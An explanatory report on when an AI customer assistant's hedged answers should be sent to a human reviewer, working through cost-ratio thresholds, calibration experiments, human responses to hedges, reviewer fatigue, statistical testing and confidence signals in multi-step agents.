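The estimated threshold can exceed 100% because it comes from a straight line fitted to the results. In practice, a model with such a threshold tends to escalate even when the hint is almost certain to be right. Model size didn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5 mini escalated less readily than the smaller GPT-5 nano. If an insurer upgraded from nano to mini, the new decisions would make sense only if an error now cost as much as two reviews instead of 11.

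The prompt didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. They also tried giving the models more room to reason. The table shows how often each model made the choice that a 75% threshold requires.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
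| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen unless it could also reason. That change alone helped GPT-5 mini by 11 points, possibly because OpenAI doesn't let users turn that model's reasoning off completely. Even with both changes, GPT-5 mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight, although the prompt included the accuracy figure it needed.

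Training fixed that problem but left the model partly dependent on the accuracy hints. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model then made the right choice at least 98% of the time on every task, including the film task, which was not part of its training. Without the hints, it made the right choice about 84% of the time.

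Without a hint, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. At a cost ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so any figure in that range leads to escalation and the mistake did no harm. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, at the edge of the range, and the model was right only 48 to 68% of the time. The model had learned Chow's rule but not how accurate its own answers were. An insurer that already knows the error rate for a type of question can apply the rule with one line of code. It most needs the training when it doesn't know the error rate, and that is when the training helps least.

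Overconfidence has the same effect as treating errors as less serious than they are. If a model overestimates its accuracy by 10 points and applies the 75% threshold, it escalates only when its true accuracy is below 65%. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average. GPT-5 mini's choices without hints implied an accuracy of 80%, close to the true 78%, but for particular groups of cases the estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

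### An explicit choice and a hedge are different signals

These experiments tested an explicit choice to escalate, so they provide no direct evidence about hedged wording. The choice to escalate should depend on both confidence and costs, while a hedge should depend only on confidence. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that a policy covers a home charger. It should send the answer if the cost ratio is 3 and escalate if the ratio is 10. "Probably" is the right word in both cases, so a model that hedges without escalating may be behaving correctly.

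An operator can account for the cost of mistakes twice. People hedge more when the consequences are serious, and a model may have learned to do the same. If the insurer warns the assistant that mistakes are expensive, the assistant may start to hedge on answers it is 95% sure of. If the insurer has also set the system to escalate more readily for the same reason, the clerk will have to review many correct answers.

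A program can interpret an explicit choice to escalate more easily than a hedge, because words like "probably" or "often" can also express a forecast, politeness or a limit on a claim's scope. But the choice depends on both the model's confidence and how it weighs a wrong answer against an unnecessary escalation, so if too many bad answers get through, the insurer can't tell which is at fault. If the model states its confidence instead, the insurer can separate the two by setting the escalation threshold itself.

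### What the formula leaves out

**Delay.** The customer with the damaged charger waited twenty minutes for a yes. If the goodwill lost in each wait costs the insurer half as much as a review, each review effectively costs 1.5, and an error that costs 10 has a cost ratio of 6.7. If the lost goodwill costs as much as two reviews, the ratio is 3.3, which is below the useful range. In the 1,000-answer example, the trigger would then cost 1,120, compared with 1,000 for reviewing nothing. Waits also grow with the queue, so a trigger that saves money on a quiet day may not after a storm.

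When an agent works through a task in steps, escalating early saves the work of the remaining steps. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) therefore adds the cost of those steps to the threshold formula. If they would cost 5% as much as an error, a threshold of 90% rises to 95%. A trigger applied to the finished answer comes too late to save that work.

If the clerk has time for only 100 of the 240 hedged answers, a plain hedge trigger doesn't rank them, so the clerk picks 100 at random and catches 25 errors on average. At a cost ratio of 10, the total cost is then 850 instead of 640. When the clerk is fully booked, the true cost of a review is the benefit of the review it displaces, rather than the clerk's wage.

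The answers most likely to be wrong are not always the best ones to check. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by

chance of error × ease of correction × severity ÷ cost of review.

The test used 720 answers about financial documents and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and reviewers could check only 144. Ranking answers by the chance of error alone gave reviewers almost the same number of wrong answers as ranking them by the full formula. But the available evidence was enough to correct only about 43 of those errors when ranking by chance of error alone, compared with about 102 when using the full formula.

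But the second ranking left more severe errors unreviewed. In one run, it never selected answers that overstated the scope of a claim, because the researchers had assumed these would be hard to correct. A clerk can still stop an answer they can't correct from going out, but the test didn't count that, so an insurer should be wary of a queue that puts easy corrections first.

The cost ratio is an average, and a few very expensive errors can dominate it. If two of the 40 missed errors in the 1,000-answer example cost 200 each and the rest cost 10, the trigger's total cost rises from 640 to 1,020, slightly more than the cost of reviewing everything. The simplest remedy is to apply the formula separately to each type of question, so that an answer about cancelling cover has a higher threshold than one about office hours.

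An organisation that couldn't survive one very bad month should accept more false alarms than the formula recommends. Stephenson illustrates this with a daily hazard that occurs about once a month and a cost ratio of 10. The system that minimises the average loss gives false alarms on about 8% of safe days and catches a little under half of the events. The system that limits the loss in an unusually bad month gives false alarms on 23% of safe days and catches about three quarters of the events. Chatrath and colleagues similarly allow for a separate cap on the probability of a severe failure.

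**Whose losses count.** The formula's result depends on which losses are included. Bachar and colleagues price an error by the business the platform loses, which leaves out harm to a person whose post was wrongly removed or to viewers of a video that should have been removed. The insurer faces the same choice. Suppose a wrong answer about rental cover costs the insurer £10 in complaint handling and leaves the customer with a £300 bill, while a review costs £5. If the insurer counts only its own losses, the cost ratio is 2, and the assistant can send any answer that is more likely right than wrong. Including the customer's bill raises the ratio to 62 and the threshold to above 98%, so a clerk should check nearly every answer about rentals, hedged or not.

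## How people respond to hedged answers

The cost calculations so far assume that a clerk corrects every wrong draft. Real reviewers miss some errors and occasionally change a right answer to a wrong one, so the saving from escalation depends on how they respond to doubtful answers.

Most of the research consists of experiments in which a user reads a hedged answer and decides whether to trust it or check it. At the insurer, a program decides which drafts need checking, and the clerk sees only those. A hedge helps a user only if it changes what they do, but the clerk has to deal with the draft anyway. The main results therefore don't transfer directly to a review queue, though the experiments do show how strongly hedges and wrong answers sway people's judgement.

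### Hedges shown to users

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people in the US answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw replies from a fictional search assistant, which were right on four questions and wrong on the other four. In two groups, half the replies opened with a hedge instead of a plain yes or no. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems ...") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems like ..."). Everyone could search the internet.

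| Group | People | Gave the assistant's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, no hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Assistant, first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Assistant, impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No assistant | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement by about 6 points and raised accuracy by about 9, compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People with no assistant scored slightly higher than any other group, which is less surprising given that the assistant was wrong half the time.

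Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so people can't have become more accurate by using them to pick out errors. Instead, seeing a few hedges apparently made people more careful with every reply. In the first-person group, people answered correctly 75.7% of the time after a hedged reply and 73.6% of the time after an unhedged one, both well above the 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge.

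Wariness helps when half the replies are wrong, but an insurer's assistant is right far more often. In an exploratory breakdown, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the reply was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the reply was right. An impersonal hedge raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% and lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1%. In the 1,000-answer example, the assistant hedges on 60 wrong answers and 180 right ones. If customers saw those hedges and reacted like the people in the experiment, first-person hedges would lead about five customers to avoid a wrong answer and about five others to abandon a right one. With impersonal hedges, about nine would avoid a wrong answer and 21 would abandon a right one. These rough estimates give the insurer little reason to show customers the hedge instead of sending the question to a clerk.

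Users seem to react to hedging even less outside the laboratory. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 real exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's answer. When the answer contained something checkable, users questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. The ratio of users who asked for evidence or confirmation to users who carried on was only 1.10 times as high after hedged answers as after other answers. The ratio of users who disputed the answer to users who carried on was 1.04 times as high. The logs don't record searches that users made elsewhere, which hedging may also prompt. In the medical experiment, 34% of people reported doing their own internet search after a first-person hedge, compared with 23% after an unhedged reply.

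Replacing the hedge with a more precise display of uncertainty doesn't clearly help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Some people saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw the uncertain words highlighted. None of these displays reliably improved accuracy. The highlighted words made people agree with the model more often, and the step-by-step scores made them less likely to check other sources. People may have treated the scores as a sign that someone had already checked the answer.

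### Judging whether an answer is right

People are poor at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones from the text alone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. Each person judged 40 answers, which came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models' own token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. People generally overestimated the answers' accuracy, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic judged no better than the rest.

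In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence followed the wording closely. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's token probability, with "not sure" on low-probability answers and "sure" on high ones. These ratings were closer to the true accuracy and separated right from wrong answers better than ratings made with the ordinary explanations. Hedges can therefore convey some of the information in a model's probabilities if the wording is matched to them.

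Longer explanations also raised people's confidence without helping them spot errors. A long explanation after "I'm not sure" may therefore partly cancel the warning. An insurer could show the clerk the hedged answer next to the relevant policy clause and leave out the model's explanation.

Hedges that matched the model's confidence helped people judge its answers but did not improve their own. On the multiple-choice questions, people answered after seeing the model's answer and were slightly less accurate than the model, at 51% against 52% with GPT-3.5 and 45% against 47% with PaLM 2. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, and the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They knew the model might be wrong but didn't know the right answer. A clerk who sees only the draft is in the same position, while a clerk with the policy on screen is closer to the people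 in the medical experiment, who could look things up.

### Where the hedges fall

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared well-placed hedges with badly placed ones. The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and GPT-4.1 chooses one from 24 similar pieces. The person can't see the model's choice. 210 people read these exchanges from the describer's side and decided whether to accept each move, undo it, ask the model to explain or give a clearer instruction. Only 36% of the moves were right.

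| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message plus a description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

People who saw the original message could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A plain description of the chosen piece helped considerably, because they could compare it with what they had asked for. An insurer's drafts could similarly cite the policy and clause they rely on, which would give the clerk something to check whether or not the draft is hedged.

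The researchers then added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which requires already knowing the answers. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. People who saw these hedges judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board.

In another group, the researchers added the same hedges wherever GPT-4.1's own uncertainty was high. They separately asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its estimates were spread over many pieces. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong and 13 were right. Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant. Acceptance of the hedged right moves fell from 87% to 49%. This comparison is only descriptive, but it suggests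 that false alarms make people much less likely to accept right moves.

Hedges placed at random would have done almost as well as the 69% figure, because 64% of all the moves were wrong. The model's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.5 on these moves. The wording was the same in both groups and made the model sound equally unsure, so the benefit of the accurate hedges came from their placement.

Poelitz and colleagues also cite the medical experiment as evidence that hedging lowers trust without improving accuracy, but this holds only when comparing hedged and unhedged replies within a group. The group that saw first-person hedges was more accurate than the group that saw none. The two experiments are reasonably consistent, since randomly placed hedges can make people more cautious overall, which helps when an assistant is often wrong. Hedges must be well placed, however, to make people cautious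 about the specific answers that warrant it.

### The same hedge in another language

People also respond differently to hedges in different languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) studied three groups of 45 bilingual people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 30 geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. With each question, they saw only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the reply or look up the answer themselves.

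The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. French and German did not differ significantly from English. Japanese speakers commonly soften statements, so a softened statement in Japanese is a weaker sign of doubt.

Models reproduce this pattern. Rathi and colleagues used example answers to prompt GPT-4o to include an expression of confidence or doubt. Of the answers that included one, 59% in Japanese and about 4% in English used a weak one, such as "it might be". A rule that escalated only answers with weak expressions would send most of these Japanese answers to a human and hardly any of the English ones, although GPT-4o was only slightly less accurate in Japanese.

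An insurer that serves customers in both languages therefore needs to measure error rates for hedged and unhedged answers separately in each language. If it relies on customers to notice the hedge, it should also expect the Japanese wording to give them less of a warning.

### From users to reviewers

A hedge helps a user partly because only some answers have one. If the rule escalates on any hedge, every draft in the clerk's queue has one, so its presence can't help the clerk find the 60 wrong drafts among the 240. The strength of the hedges might give some guidance, but otherwise the clerk has to check the drafts against the policy.

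Seeing a model's draft answer can make people less accurate when the draft is wrong. In the medical experiment, when the assistant was wrong, people who saw its unhedged reply answered correctly 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people who had no assistant. Experts may be affected too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

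Hiding the draft from the clerk isn't clearly better, though, because most hedged drafts are correct and correct drafts help. At the rates in the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges would get about 192 of the 240 cases right, and people who saw no draft would get about 179. A clerk could look up the policy first and then read the draft, which might keep most of the draft's benefit and avoid some of its influence. Kim and colleagues did not test that order.

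Clerks have an advantage over most users because they see many drafts from the same model. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) found that people learn from repeated experience to correct for an AI's confidence signals. If clerks are told how cases turned out, they could similarly learn that answers with "probably" are usually right on questions about cover and often wrong on disputes. But a clerk who handles only escalated drafts learns nothing about the unhedged ones.

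### False alarms and attention

Three quarters of the drafts in the clerk's queue are right. A clerk who approves a long run of correct drafts may stop reading closely. The evidence on this comes from settings such as security monitoring and medicine, not from queues of hedged answers.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how people who are repeatedly asked for approval eventually give it by reflex. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise warns that reviewers who must approve every decision start rubber-stamping as the volume grows. Both discuss human oversight in general, so they don't show how many false alarms a clerk can tolerate.

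The problem is well known among analysts who watch computer networks for attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) attributes much of it to the rarity of real attacks, which makes most alerts false even when the detector is accurate. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events will produce about 100 false alerts for every real one. The share of false alarms in the insurer's queue would also rise as its assistant improved, as in the earlier case where only six of 204 escalated drafts were wrong.

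Flags can also help hold a reviewer's attention, even when many are false. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers checked AI-made product adverts with the help of AI judges that marked possible faults. The judge for product errors flagged 70% of all scenes, many of them wrongly. One reviewer worked without flags and marked only 38% of the scenes that most of the other reviewers had marked, while the judge had flagged 96% of them. The comparison is biased in the judge's favour because the other reviewers could see its flags, but it still suggests that an unaided reviewer can miss a lot.

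Some apparent false alarms also turn out to be justified. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) tested an AI agent that rated how urgently patients at home needed attention. It rated 22.5% of 467 readings as more urgent than most human reviewers did, and 8.1% as less urgent. Two doctors re-examined the 17 cases where the agent had been far more cautious than the reviewers. One doctor considered two of the ratings excessive, and the other considered one excessive. In the other cases, the agent had often picked up something a single reading doesn't show, such as a trend over several days. Similarly, a clerk who approves a hedged draft unchanged may have confirmed a point that was in fact doubtful, so the approval rate alone is a poor measure of wasted work.

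*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching whether reviewers disagree with the AI less often over time or as they tire. It also recommends rotating people between tasks and not assigning review to anyone who gains when an answer is approved. At the insurer, a clerk with a target for drafts cleared per hour would have such an incentive. A falling rate of disagreement can also mean that the drafts have improved, so the insurer would need someone else to recheck a sample of the approved ones.

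### When the clerk misses errors

If the clerk catches 80% of the wrong drafts in the queue, 12 of the 60 hedged errors in the 1,000-answer example still reach customers, along with the 40 unhedged errors. With these 52 errors and a cost ratio of 10, the total cost rises from 640 to 240 + 520 = 760.

The table shows the totals for other catch rates at the same cost ratio.

| Errors the clerk catches | Review nothing | Review everything | Review hedged answers |
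|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 640 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,200 | 760 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 1,400 | 880 |
| 40% | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,000 |

Imperfect review does the most harm to the policy of reviewing everything, because that policy relies on the clerk to catch every error. The real gap may be wider than the table shows, since reviewing everything gives the clerk four times as many drafts, only one in ten of them wrong, and the clerk would probably become less attentive.

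If the clerk catches a share k of the errors, the earlier condition for the hedge trigger to be the cheapest policy becomes

k × u < c/L < k × h,

where u and h are the error rates of unhedged and hedged answers and L/c is the cost ratio. With k at 80%, the trigger is cheapest at cost ratios from 5 to about 24, instead of from 4 to 19. At a ratio of 10, it stops paying when the clerk catches fewer than 40% of the errors. A clerk who sees only the draft, or who has begun to approve by reflex, could plausibly do that badly.

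These figures also assume that the clerk never introduces an error into a correct draft. If the clerk catches 80% of the errors but introduces errors into 5% of the 180 correct drafts, nine more errors reach customers and the cost rises from 760 to 850. The trigger then saves 150 compared with no review, less than half of the 360 it saves with a perfect clerk.

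## Testing a hedge trigger and adding other signals

These savings depend on the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers. Both rates vary with the model and the kind of question, so the insurer has to measure them on its own cases rather than take them from a published study. The unhedged rate is easier to neglect because nobody normally reviews those answers.

### How to run the test

1. The insurer writes down what counts as a hedge, whether that is a word list or a scoring model, and doesn't change it once grading starts. If it adjusts the list after seeing which answers were wrong, the trigger will look better on those answers than it will on new ones.
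2. It draws customers' real questions at random from recent traffic and answers them with the model, prompt and policy documents that the live system uses.
3. It samples the two groups separately. If the assistant hedges 24% of its answers, a plain sample of 100 contains only about 24 hedged ones. Drawing 100 hedged and 200 unhedged answers gives usable figures for both.
4. People grade both groups against the current policies, with the groups mixed together. They mark the claim and ignore the wording, so "probably covers the charger" is right if the policy covers the charger.
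5. The insurer calculates the error rate in each group and puts an upper bound on the rate among unhedged answers.

Suppose the insurer grades only the answers that the trigger escalates. In the 1,000-answer example, the clerk sees 240 drafts, 60 of them wrong. The queue would look the same if 300 of the 760 unhedged answers were wrong instead of 40. Unhedged answers would then be wrong 39% of the time and hedged ones 25% of the time, so the clerk would be checking the more accurate group. Complaints would eventually expose some of the missed errors, but only those that customers discover.

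### How many clean answers are enough

Suppose graders check n unhedged answers and find no errors. The true error rate, e, may still be above zero, because a small sample can easily miss rare errors. The chance of drawing n right answers in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 4.95% for 59 answers, so finding no errors in 59 answers supports the statement "under 5%" at 95% confidence. It gives 0.99% for 300 answers, which supports "under 1%". Dividing 3 by the number of answers is a good approximation. Supporting "under 5%" takes 93 answers if there is one error and 124 if there are two.

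When the sample contains errors, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, which most statistics software can calculate. Suppose graders find 10 errors in 200 unhedged answers and 25 in 100 hedged ones. The observed error rates are 5% and 25%, which would make the trigger the cheapest policy when an error costs 4 to 20 times as much as a review. But the unhedged rate could plausibly be as high as 8.3% and the hedged rate as low as 18%, so the sample supports the trigger only at cost ratios from about 5.6 to 12. An insurer whose errors cost 15 times as much as a review would need to grade more unhedged answers before letting them go out unchecked.

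Trying several word lists on one sample also weakens the result, because one may do well by luck. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) handles the same problem for confidence thresholds by dividing the 5% allowance by the number of options tried. With this correction, an insurer that tries 20 lists and keeps the best would need 117 clean answers, instead of 59, to support "under 5%".

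### Small models under a guarantee

Shen used this kind of bound to decide when a small model may answer without a human. In the study, 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters made 25,168 predictions on two sets of multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. One set covered school science, and the other, TruthfulQA, was designed to elicit common misconceptions. For each of the 22 pairs of model and question set, Shen used 200 graded questions to look for a confidence threshold that would keep the error rate among unescalated answers at or below 20%, with 95% statistical confidence.

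Only three pairs had such a threshold.

| Model and questions | Error rate without escalation | Share answered without a human | Error rate among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, science | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, science | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, misconceptions | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

In the first two rows, the models passed mainly because they were accurate, and their stated confidence contributed little. Confidence contributed substantially only in the third row, where more than half the questions had to go to a human. The AUROC of stated confidence was at most 0.66 for any pair and close to 0.5 for most.

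No pair qualified for a limit of 10%, partly because 200 questions are too few. Even with 16 errors in 200, a rate of 8%, the true rate could still be about 12%.

The test set was also flawed because the version Shen used listed the correct option first for all 817 TruthfulQA questions. A program that always picked the first option would have scored 100%, but it scored 24.8% after Shen shuffled the options. An insurer could easily introduce a similar flaw by, for example, drawing its sample from a week when most customers asked about the same storm and the answer was nearly always yes.

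These results concern stated numbers from small models on multiple-choice questions, so they apply to hedges only by analogy. But the bound applies directly, because it requires only a rule for which answers to escalate.

### Why rescaling doesn't help and thresholds don't transfer

Shen found that rescaling overconfident numbers with a formula fitted to graded answers can repair calibration almost completely. For Gemma 3 1B on the science questions, it cut the calibration error from 0.69 to 0.03, but the model's AUROC stayed at 0.52, barely better than guessing.

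Rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't improve the ranking or make new escalation queues possible. If a formula turns 95% into 70% and 90% into 55%, a threshold of 92% on the old scale and one of 60% on the new scale escalate the same answers. Rescaling does bring the numbers closer to actual accuracy, so a manager who wants 80% accuracy knows roughly where to set the threshold. Similarly, the numbers assigned to hedges affect the ranking only if they change the order of the words.

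Temperature scaling, a common method, can't always repair the scale either. It pulls every number towards 50% but never past it, so a model that always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time will stay overconfident whatever the setting. Eight of the 22 pairs ran into this limit.

Shen also took thresholds that met the 20% limit on science questions and applied them to the misconception questions. All five models in this test exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The models' typical stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets, but they were much less accurate on the misconception questions. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 76% of the science questions and 51% of the misconception questions. The science threshold let through 96% of its answers to the misconception questions, and about half of those were wrong.

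Rescaling the numbers separately for each set brought Gemma 3 12B from 12.6 points over the limit to 0.9 points over, although the model then answered only 35% of the questions itself. Rescaling did not help Llama, whose numbers hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Hedges also mean different things in different tasks, so the insurer should expect to test its trigger separately on coverage questions and on disputed claims.

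### Escalating on more than one signal

If rescaling can't catch more errors, the insurer needs new information. The simplest way to add a second signal is to escalate an answer if it contains a hedge or triggers the second signal. Take the 1,000 answers again, with hedges on 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 180 of the 900 right ones. Suppose a second signal, such as a stated confidence below 80%, flags half the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, independently of the hedges.

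| Escalate when | Errors caught | False alarms | Cost at ratio 3 | Cost at ratio 5 | Cost at ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is hedged | 60 | 180 | 360 | 440 | 640 |
| Either signal fires | 80 | 288 | 428 | 468 | 568 |
| Both signals fire | 30 | 27 | 267 | 407 | 757 |

Escalating on either signal catches 20 more errors than escalating on hedges alone but takes 128 more reviews, so it is better only if a missed error costs more than 6.4 times as much as a review. Below that ratio, the insurer may do better to escalate only when both signals are present.

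Real signals are rarely independent. Hedges and stated percentages both reflect the model's confidence, so they will often miss the same errors. If the second signal caught only 8 of the 40 errors that the hedges missed, with the same 108 extra false alarms, it would be worth adding only above a cost ratio of 14.5. A signal from outside the model, such as a log entry showing that a policy file didn't open, is more likely to catch errors that the hedges miss. False alarms also increase quickly as signals are added. If five independent signals each fired on 10% of right answers, 41% of right answers would go to the clerk.

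The alternative is to train a small model that combines the signals. Bachar and colleagues did this for content moderation, using three kinds of signal. The first was the token probabilities of the possible verdicts, including the gap between the top two. The second was the language model's stated confidence. The third was whether the language model chose one of two "inconclusive" verdicts, one for missing evidence and one for a gap in the rules. They left out signals from written reasoning because the reasoning made the models more confident without improving calibration.

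For GPT-4o mini's judgements on text posts, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best single signal. As calculated earlier, it caught about as many errors as the token-probability rule with fewer than half the reviews, but saved almost nothing at the study's prices. After the same correction to the other models' published costs, the predictor roughly broke even for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and cost more than no review for the other four models. At a cost ratio of 10, though, GPT-4o mini's predictor would cost the equivalent of about 650 reviews, compared with 820 for the token-probability rule and 900 for reviewing everything.

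On short videos, the predictor raised the AUROC for GPT-4o mini from 0.84 to 0.89 but lowered it for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 0.75 to 0.68. Each test set contained only 45 errors, so some of the variation may be chance.

Bachar and colleagues suggest handling the two "inconclusive" verdicts differently. Cases with missing evidence would go to senior reviewers, while gaps in the rules would be a reason to update the guidelines. An insurer could similarly separate "I can't find this customer's policy", which a clerk can fix, from "the policy doesn't settle this", which may require someone to rewrite the policy.

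A predictor must be trained on many graded answers, including some that were not escalated. Bachar and colleagues trained theirs on about 3,500 judgements of text posts. If the insurer trained one only on drafts from the clerk's queue, the training data would contain no examples of errors in unhedged drafts.

### Asking the model to check its own answer

Another way to get a second signal is to show the model its answer and ask whether it is correct. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, again using school science questions and TruthfulQA. Each model chose an answer and then judged it "True" or "False". The signal was the probability the model gave to "True".

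On the science questions, self-checking raised Qwen2.5 7B's AUROC to 0.886, from 0.555 with the average token probability of the answer. If a system kept the half of the answers with the highest scores, the error rate among them would fall from 36% to 12%. On TruthfulQA, the same check lowered TinyLlama's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.363. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones, so an insurer using that signal would do better to escalate the answers the model approved than the ones it rejected.

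Self-checking seems to work when the model made a mistake while working out the answer, and to fail when the model relies on false information. Phalod offers this as an interpretation, because the two question sets also differ in other ways. It fits the rental example, where a model that relies on last year's policy terms will probably mark its own wrong answer as correct because the check uses the same terms.

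Much of the benefit was available without a second query. Adding up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, instead of averaging them, gave Qwen2.5 7B an AUROC of 0.753 on the science questions and 0.742 on TruthfulQA, where self-checking reached 0.667. The comparison is slightly uneven because the two scoring methods sometimes select different answers. Still, an insurer with access to token probabilities should try the summed score first. It should also test the wording of the check, since changing the prompt raised one model's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

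### Doubt that disappears between steps

Suppose the insurer now uses an agent that works in steps instead of answering each question in one go. It searches for the customer's policy, finds two people with the same name and picks the more likely one. It passes the policy number to a second component, which reads the rental clause, and a third writes "Your policy pays for a rental car during repairs." The only real doubt arose in the first step, and the final answer gives no sign of it.

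Uncertainty can be lost when one component of an agent system passes its output to the next, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call "confidence laundering" in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. Components usually exchange finished items such as a search query, a policy number or a filled-in form. A near-tie between two customers and a certain match both produce a single policy number. The next component may later detect that something is wrong, but the number alone doesn't show whether the match was uncertain.

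In their experiments, models that received an uncertainty signal along with earlier results were less overconfident than models that didn't. Shi and colleagues prefer to pass on part of the first model's internal activations. In a test with one small model, the activations revealed its uncertainty better than a score or a written note did. But passing them on requires access to the models' internals, and a clerk couldn't read them. For most companies, a required field for doubts at every step is more practical.

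A similar requirement can apply to the last step. *AutoHealth* (2026) describes a system of agents that builds predictive models from health data. The system's final report must include a section on uncertainty explaining when human review should take priority. That section can include only the doubts that reached the component writing it.

Even a complete record of an agent's doubts is hard to combine into one probability that the whole task is right. If an agent takes ten independent steps, each with a 97% chance of being right, it has only a 74% chance of getting them all right, although no single step is doubtful enough to deserve a hedge. Steps often aren't independent, and then multiplying their probabilities can give the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time and depend on the same coin flip. The chance that both succeed is 50%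 if they need the same side and zero if they need opposite sides, but multiplying gives 25% in either case.

Lin and colleagues also tracked agents through simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in its next action and its chance of completing the task.

| | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 51% | 32% |
| Stated minus actual chance of success, steps 1–10 | −12 points | +30 points |
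| Stated minus actual chance of success, steps 41–50 | +42 points | +83 points |
| Position of first error | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Stated confidence in the action at first error | 86% | 84% |
| Tasks completed despite an error | 10% | 8% |
| AUROC of the stated chance of success | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AUROC of the step number alone | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The first error usually came early, when the agent was confident in its action. The agent later recovered in about six in ten of the tasks with an error, but recovering usually left it too few of its 50 steps to finish the task. A reviewer who sees only the final report would usually be too late. The number of steps taken also predicted failure better than the agents' forecasts did, because tasks that were going badly ran on towards the limit. An insurer could therefore escalate any case that takes unusually many steps,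 whether or not the agent expresses doubt. This won't work everywhere. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions in about three steps each, the step count was useless and the model's forecasts ranked its answers better, though they were still badly overconfident.

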